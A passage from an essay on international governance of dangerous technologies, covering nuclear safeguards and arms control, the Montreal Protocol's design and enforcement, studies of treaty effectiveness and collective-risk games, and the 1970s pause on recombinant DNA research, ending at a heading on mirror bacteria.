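material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should finish with 90 kg. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, someone might have taken the missing 2 kg to make weapons, it might be stuck in the pipes, or the gap might be a measurement error. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storage halls show whether anyone has moved material, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

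The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

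Critics consider these targets lax. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and the agency itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, well within the month allowed for detection.

Accounting also gets less reliable as plants get bigger. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and its accounts have a standard error of 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. About 3.3 times that much, or some 260 kg, would have to be missing for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. At such a plant they have to rely on cameras and a near-constant presence. Ordinary power reactors are much easier to check, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

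Nuclear inspection works at all because a bomb needs scarce material from large plants, unlike the bomb in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. Anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI has to find something inspectors can count just as easily.

### Iraq and the sites nobody had declared

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights to search the country, and they found a large secret weapons programme. It included equipment that separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered.

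The accounts had been accurate for what they covered, but a state that builds a second, secret set of plants leaves them out. Inspectors had the right to request a "special inspection" at other sites, but they had not used it to look for undeclared sites in Iraq. They also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, which would have broken the rules at a declared site as well.

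The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles left by enrichment, which are very hard to clean away. The protocol, which was designed to find secret plants, came 52 years after the first warning. It is voluntary, though about 140 states now have it in force. Iran applied it for some years and stopped in 2021.

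North Korea shows how little detection achieves without enforcement. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples of its plutonium and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The agency could only report the matter to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has a veto. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for several years, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding.

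### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine do: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, after which inspectors checked its account of what it had produced. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

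The treaty deserves only part of the credit for this result. Kennedy was talking about what states might do, and many that could have built a bomb had little wish to. American protection made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into stopping their programmes. Nielsen gives much of the credit to the "cartel of nuclear countries" that controls fissile material. The treaty probably helped most by reassuring neighbours, since a government that can see its rival's reactors under inspection has less reason to start its own programme.

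The number of warheads has also fallen a long way. It peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). By January 2026 it was 12,187, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook. The United States and Russia hold about 86 per cent of them, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

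This decline came from the end of the Cold War, from treaties between Washington and Moscow, and from decisions in 1991 by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without formal verification. IAEA inspectors had almost nothing to do with it. The treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads mounted on them. Neither country has ever let the other's inspectors confirm that it was dismantling warheads.

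The decline may also end soon. Much of it came from dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up. The usable stock has already grown. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that armed forces had about 9,745 warheads available in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert.

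### How much was luck

Nielsen notes that even after the cuts, there are enough warheads to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people. No emergency service could respond to an attack on that scale, so safety depends almost entirely on prevention. People disagree about whether the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is due to skill or luck.

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, physicists miscalculated how the lithium in a hydrogen bomb would react. According to Nielsen, the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed a disputed number. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not in that one. Careful work made both errors less likely, but it did not determine which one the physicists would make.

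Close calls in the armed forces are harder to interpret. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual telling, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on high clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket flames.

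The evidence doesn't fully support Nielsen's claim that on each occasion one man chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. The story of the captain's order depends heavily on one crew member, Vadim Orlov, who told it decades later, and other Soviet submariners disputed parts of it. Even if the captain had fired, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had to decide how to respond, and both were looking for a way to end the crisis. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown no attack, and historians of the Soviet system doubt that its leaders would have fired on a satellite warning alone. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who reviewed the known episodes in 2017, credits prudence and working controls more than luck.

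These doubts weaken the claim that Arkhipov and Petrov each saved the world, but they still leave considerable risk. Suppose there were ten such incidents during the Cold War, each with only a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of at least one leading to war would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the world could have been lucky to get through all ten incidents even if each was unlikely to end in war.

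Governments learned from some of these scares. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The fallout from Castle Bravo turned public opinion against nuclear testing in the atmosphere, which contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty nine years later.

### What the Pugwash scientists can claim

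Castle Bravo also alarmed scientists. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto that warned of human extinction and called on scientists to meet. In 1957 twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences have continued since, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had done most to organise them.

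Admirers credit Pugwash with a part in several treaties, including the test ban and the NPT. In the best-documented example, American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic instruments that could record underground tests without foreign inspectors having to live in the country. The Soviet government took up the idea within months, but the United States also wanted inspectors to visit. The two sides could not agree on the number of visits, and the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests.

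Pugwash therefore got at least one technical idea into official talks, and it kept scientists in contact when their governments had few other channels. Historians cannot easily tell whether it changed the outcome of any treaty, because several participants also advised their governments and officials were often discussing the same ideas among themselves.

### No limits and no negotiations

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections ended well before the limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation but pledged to respect the caps (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Satellites could still count missile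 silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. President Putin had offered to keep to the caps for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump turned him down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association.

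In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gives the American government's argument for letting the treaty lapse, which is that it did not limit China or cover Russia's short-range weapons. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). A government that expects to have to deter two large rivals at once may well want more than 1,550 deployed warheads. But ending the limits on Russia did nothing to limit China, and keeping the caps for another year would have done little harm while diplomats tried to include China. China refuses to join, arguing that its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

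The NPT's members fared no better when they met in New York in the spring to review the treaty. They work by consensus, so a few governments can prevent any agreement. On 22 May, after four weeks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on an agreed document. It was the third review conference in a row to end without one, and the last agreed document dates from 2010.

Viet attributed the deadlock mainly to a sentence about Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that a single regional dispute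 also deadlocked each of the conferences in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes.

That would probably produce more agreed documents, but they might not contain much. Viet said that delegates disagreed about more than one section. By the last day, negotiators had removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, along with any mention of North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The failure changed no one's legal duties, and inspectors can keep working without a final document. The greater danger is that non-nuclear states come to see the promise to disarm as empty and lose interest in keeping their own.

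On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits and no timetable. Kimball points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

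The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests bringing China into both arrangements. More ambitiously, all three countries could voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach even if it loads every launcher it has. The promise would constrain China little for now, but it could become unstable without formal verification.

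## The ozone treaty, and why most treaties achieve less

The Montreal Protocol, under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best evidence that humanity can act together on a worldwide danger. Every country has joined it. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it holds all members to the same end point, though it gave poorer countries more time to reach it.

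The ozone layer lies mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower air, so they drift upwards for years until strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it reacts with ozone, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In a passage in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, Molina recalled that he and Rowland took the warning to politicians and the press because they saw no other way to get society to act.

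A few countries, including the United States, banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989.

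The first binding rule therefore came 15 years after the first warning, compared with 25 years for nuclear weapons. The first working check came at the same time, because stations around the world had been measuring CFCs in the air since the late 1970s and could be used from the start to test whether the world total was falling as it should. If it wasn't, their measurements could not show who was responsible. Members relied on each other's reports of what they made and traded for that, and scientists did not trace a large violation to particular provinces until 2019.

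The ozone hole had time to form in fifteen years, but governments still signed the treaty in 1987 before scientists had settled that CFCs were causing it. According to a summary by the International Science Council, the scholars Charles Sabel and David Victor describe the initial agreement as "thin" because negotiators still disagreed about the risk.

### Limits that tighten without a new treaty

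The original deal required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, which would not have saved the ozone layer. Its procedure for changing the limits was more important.

At least every four years, panels of experts assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of losing it and the available substitutes. The panel on substitutes includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, so governments learn which uses firms could give up now and which would take longer. The members can then adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the rich members and most of the poorer ones. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries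 that ratify it.

In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996, a change that took effect within ten months. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) counts seven rounds of adjustment and amendment in the protocol's first 11 years. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, took 11 years just to begin its first period of limits.

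The ozone treaty let governments start with a weak rule while they knew little and tighten it once they knew more. This is a good answer to the pacing problem and a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma. It worked because the harm built up gradually, so a rule that was too weak in 1987 could still be corrected in 1990.

Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to substitutes. Rich countries finance the fund in proportion to their United Nations dues, and had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. That is very little for a worldwide change in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam. China and India, which had large populations and fast-growing demand for refrigerators, joined only after the members agreed to set up the fund.

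### How trade limits turn free riders into members

Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the protocol's text on trade, they had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to non-members starting in 1993. They also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members. A non-member can escape the bans by showing that it keeps to the limits anyway. A member that has not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so it can face trade restrictions too.

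These restrictions can change whether a country is better off joining. The following example uses invented numbers but follows Barrett's reasoning. Suppose there are 21 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and each country that gives them up produces a benefit of 1 for every country, including itself. A country that joins is therefore 4 worse off than if it had stayed out, whatever the others do, even though each would gain 16 if all of them joined. Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading with each other in CFCs and related products, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5.

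| Other countries that have joined | Join (no trade limits) | Stay out (no trade limits) | Join (trade limits) | Stay out (trade limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 10 |

Without trade limits, a country always does better by 4 if it stays out of the treaty. With them, it does equally well in or out when 14 others have joined, which game theorists call the tipping point. Above that number, countries do better inside, so every remaining country has a reason to join and no member has a reason to leave.

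Below the tipping point, trade limits make things worse for the countries that join, because a lone member gives up CFCs and loses its trading partners too. The negotiators therefore delayed the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested similar rules in a laboratory. In some groups, any single player could tie trade to a public good. In others, enough players to reach the tipping point had to agree first. Groups under the stricter rule tried this less often but coordinated on it more reliably, and their players earned more overall.

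Trade restrictions also have to be severe enough. In the example, if a country lost less than 0.2 for each trading partner cut off, it would do better outside the treaty even if every other country joined. But severe restrictions are often not credible, because the countries that impose them lose trade too. Barrett argues that the ozone threat was credible because members' own cuts would achieve little if CFC factories moved to non-members and exported from there, and a trade ban would prevent that. He adds that the threat was enough, so members never had to impose the restrictions.

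Some direct evidence supports this account. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 analysis in which Ulrich Wagner finds that early adoption by some countries led others to follow. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, in a World Bank paper in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental*, find that countries with more exposure to trade agreements ratified the protocol's amendments faster.

It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed to the treaty's success, because so much else favoured it. Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, the expected deaths from skin cancer made that harm very large, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The firms that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes. Sabel and Victor instead stress that chemical companies and local regulators worked out the solutions together as they went along. China and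 India waited for the fund, which suggests that the threat of trade limits was not enough for them on its own. All of these factors probably mattered, and a treaty on a technology with no good substitute would lack several of them.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The hardest test of enforcement came after the phase-out was supposed to be over. Since 2006, members had reported almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some, but those leaks should have slowly declined.

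Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions from atmospheric measurements alone. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held roughly 5 million tonnes of the gas, and sunlight destroys about 100,000 tonnes of that each year. If the total falls by only 33,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 67,000 tonnes. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that emissions had averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 tonnes (25 per cent) more than before 2012. The increase was uncertain by 5,000 tonnes either way but clearly above zero, and leaks from old equipment could not easily explain it.

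The measurements pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam makers in China that same year, and many admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan, which are often downwind of China, to trace much of the increase to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government carried out a nationwide enforcement campaign, and world emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 10,000, in 2019 and 2020. That is lower than before the rise, so most of the illegal production had probably stopped.

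Enforcement was quick once scientists had published the evidence, but detection was slow. The extra emissions began around 2013, about five years before anyone reported them. Some of the illegal CFC-11 is still sealed inside foam and will leak out for decades. Monitoring stations could trace only about half of the increase, because large parts of the world have no station close enough to pick up local sources. Coverage may be getting worse. Refresher's *Ozónová vrstva sa hojí. Európu napriek tomu sužujú vysoké dávky ÚV žiarenia* reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the number of stations has dropped from 130 to 110 and that the losses are in critical areas.

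The episode is weaker evidence of whether the treaty could force an unwilling government to comply. The other members imposed no trade penalty on China, and its government had little to gain from protecting small foam makers who were breaking Chinese law. North Korea's government, by contrast, was running the programme that inspectors had caught. Violations of the ozone treaty were also easier to detect, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and a country can't hide its emissions by refusing to admit inspectors.

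### The state of the ozone layer

According to the most recent full assessment, from 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have declined by about a third relative to pre-ozone-hole levels since their peak around 2000. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

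The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of records. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the hole covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, an area larger than North America. American government scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps cold air over the Antarctic. They estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

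The IISD article credits the ozone treaties with preventing 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone by 2100. Estimates like this compare the real world with one in which CFC use kept growing. Some countries would surely have restricted CFCs without a treaty, so the treaties deserve somewhat less credit. Preventing even a tenth as many deaths would justify what countries have paid into the fund.

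The ozone layer will recover about 90 years after the first warning, even though governments reacted fairly quickly. There is no practical way to remove CFCs from the air, so the only option is to stop emitting them and wait.

### Whether other treaties work

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. They pooled the results of 82 of these. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), they found no measurable effect overall.

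They also compared four features of treaty design outside trade and finance: enforcement and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion, made a detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries seemed to achieve less, perhaps because reaching consensus weakens the text.

The result for trade is easy to believe, since trading partners can retaliate in kind. Barrett gives the example of the American tariffs on imported steel in 2002, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on goods including Florida oranges, and President Bush, less than a year from a presidential election, dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable threat. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes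 in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it. Canada was about 30 per cent above its target in 2005 and later withdrew from the treaty without penalty.

However, the review's title claims more than its method can support. The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, so the team converted each result into a Z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-score measures the strength of the statistical evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect. Suppose two studies each find that a treaty reduced some harm by 10 per cent. One has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the other, with four times as much data, has a standard error of 2.5. Their Z-scores are 2 and 4, although the treaties did equally well. Economists can observe trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year,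 while wars and weapons programmes are rare, so trade treaties could score higher partly because they are easier to study.

Failing to find an effect also does not show that there is none. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, acknowledges that many treaties in the weaker fields have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit. Many studies compare members with non-members. This would miss much of what the Montreal Protocol achieved, because every country has joined and the ozone layer would protect non-members too. A similar problem arises with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because much of its benefit goes to the neighbours of the states that comply.

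The effects of treaties are also hard to measure because countries choose which ones to join. If a government signs a treaty because it already intended to behave that way, the treaty looks more effective than it is. A repressive government may sign a human rights treaty to win favour abroad, which makes the treaty look useless or even harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this as one reason why the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, one of their strangest results. Political scientists had argued about such selection for years before the review. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* compared similar countries and found that treaties did change behaviour, and that much of the disagreement came from the choice of statistical model.

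The same problem affects the finding about enforcement. Governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they expect to keep, so treaties with penalties might do better even if the penalties did nothing. The finding also depends on what counts as enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan published before the review, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement along with fines, though naming and shaming is much weaker than a trade ban.

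Hoffman notes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the review also found larger effects at signing than at ratification, and none when treaties came into legal force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by changing what governments regard as normal, but it could also mean that governments sign once they have already begun to change. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that treaties work mainly through legal penalties. The review is therefore a good reason to doubt that signing a treaty will solve a problem, but only moderate evidence that adding penalties would make the treaty effective.

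### Games about a shared catastrophe

Laboratory games avoid the problem of selection, because the experimenter decides who plays under which rules. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one of the best known, designed by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008). Six players started with €40 each and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost all of their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

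A player who contributed a fair share of €20 was sure to keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. So it made sense to pay at the highest risk and to keep the money at the lowest. Even so, only half of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most of the groups that failed did so narrowly, so their players gave up much of their money and still faced the risk.

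Milinski's players could see one another's contributions but could not discuss a plan. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players propose a group target and make a pledge before paying. They divided 400 students in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15, while an equal share of 15 chips cost each player €6.

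Eight of the ten groups reached the target, and the other two failed because one person in each contributed far less than promised. When players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, groups contributed about 77 chips on average, roughly half of what they had pledged, and none of the ten avoided the loss. Ten more groups faced both kinds of uncertainty and did no better.

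Cooperation collapsed because the wide uncertainty about the threshold left players without a selfish reason to keep contributing. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the others contribute 135, a player who holds back saves €6 and loses more than €15. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit of the chip, while the chip costs its buyer €1. The group gains €2 from it, so everyone would like the others to pay. With these payoffs, a range of about 16 chips or less would have given players a selfish reason to keep contributing. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested the general prediction that cooperation survives a small uncertainty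 about the threshold but fails when the uncertainty is large, and the results supported it.

Warnings about an uncertain threshold still have some use. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people in such games cooperate more than they do when there is no threshold. But for most dangerous technologies, nobody can locate the threshold within a narrow range, and further research may not do so in time.

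These games are better evidence about incentives than about how governments behave. The players were mostly students who risked a few tens of euros of the experimenters' money. Governments answer to voters and industries, have rivals, differ hugely in wealth, and negotiate for decades. The long negotiations should make cooperation easier, since a government that breaks its word may need its partners later. But governments often dispute whether a danger is real, which makes cooperation harder than it was for the players, who all accepted the experimenter's word.

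The ozone negotiators had no known threshold either, and they did not set a safe level of CFCs. In the game's terms, the trade limits replaced an uncertain loss from a damaged atmosphere with a fairly certain loss of trade. Barrett and Dannenberg draw this lesson for climate treaties and recommend trade restrictions or shared technical standards rather than relying on fear of catastrophe. The approach depends on members controlling something outsiders need and being willing to withhold it.

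## Scientists who paused their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Governments negotiated the nuclear and ozone treaties after bombs and CFCs were in use. Biologists have twice tried to act earlier, by holding back from experiments before anyone was hurt. In 1974 they paused some recombinant DNA experiments until they could agree on how to do them safely. In 2024 another group asked that nobody create mirror life, which some of them had once hoped to do.

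### A pause of seven months

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. If the hybrid got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, it might carry tumour genes from person to person. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes how about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily that year discussed such hazards until midnight. Berg decided not to put the hybrid into bacteria.

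The technique soon became much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco showed that bacteria would copy plasmids (small rings of DNA) that contained foreign genes. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that scientists who heard about this at a conference published a letter asking the American academies to study the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the researchers who wrote to request plasmids wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

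On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a second letter, in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light.

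The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with suitable precautions and that a few should wait. Berg worried that governments would impose their own standards if the scientists' proposals looked self-serving. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* quotes his advice to "start high and work down".

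### Matching containment to risk

According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference adopted two principles. Scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that these estimates would be largely intuitive at first, and that scientists would revise them as they learned more.

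On 23 June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on the principles. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required a combination of physical and biological containment for the rest. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. EK2, a widely required level, allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to keep or pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Physical barriers were still needed, because a litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, and spilling it could release 10,000 capable of keeping or passing on the DNA.

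Researchers could trade one kind of containment for the other. Random fragments of primate DNA seemed especially likely to contain viruses that infect people. A laboratory cloning them could work at P4 with an EK2 strain, or at P3 with a strain whose weakness had been confirmed by further tests, including tests in animals.

Estimates of the risk fell as evidence came in. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to colonise the gut poorly. To test a bad case, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the guidelines altogether. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would also cover natural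 pathogens and toxins, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

The first binding rule came three years after the 1973 letter, compared with lags of 15 years for the ozone layer and 25 for nuclear weapons. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. The first check, a requirement that universities set up committees to review the work, came at the same time but was weak. In 1977 a San Francisco team cloning the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and the breach became public only months later.

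The scientists reached agreement in a few days partly by leaving out the hardest questions. They did not discuss gene therapy or biological weapons, although the treaty banning such weapons came into force the following month. Sundaram notes that the only non-scientists present were some journalists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The public became involved in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined them. The residents decided that the work could proceed with a few extra precautions, which suggests that including more non-scientists at Asilomar would not necessarily have led to a ban.

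Recombinant DNA proved much safer than people had feared, so nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm. The pause is good evidence that scientists can stop work briefly when they expect to resume it soon.

### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

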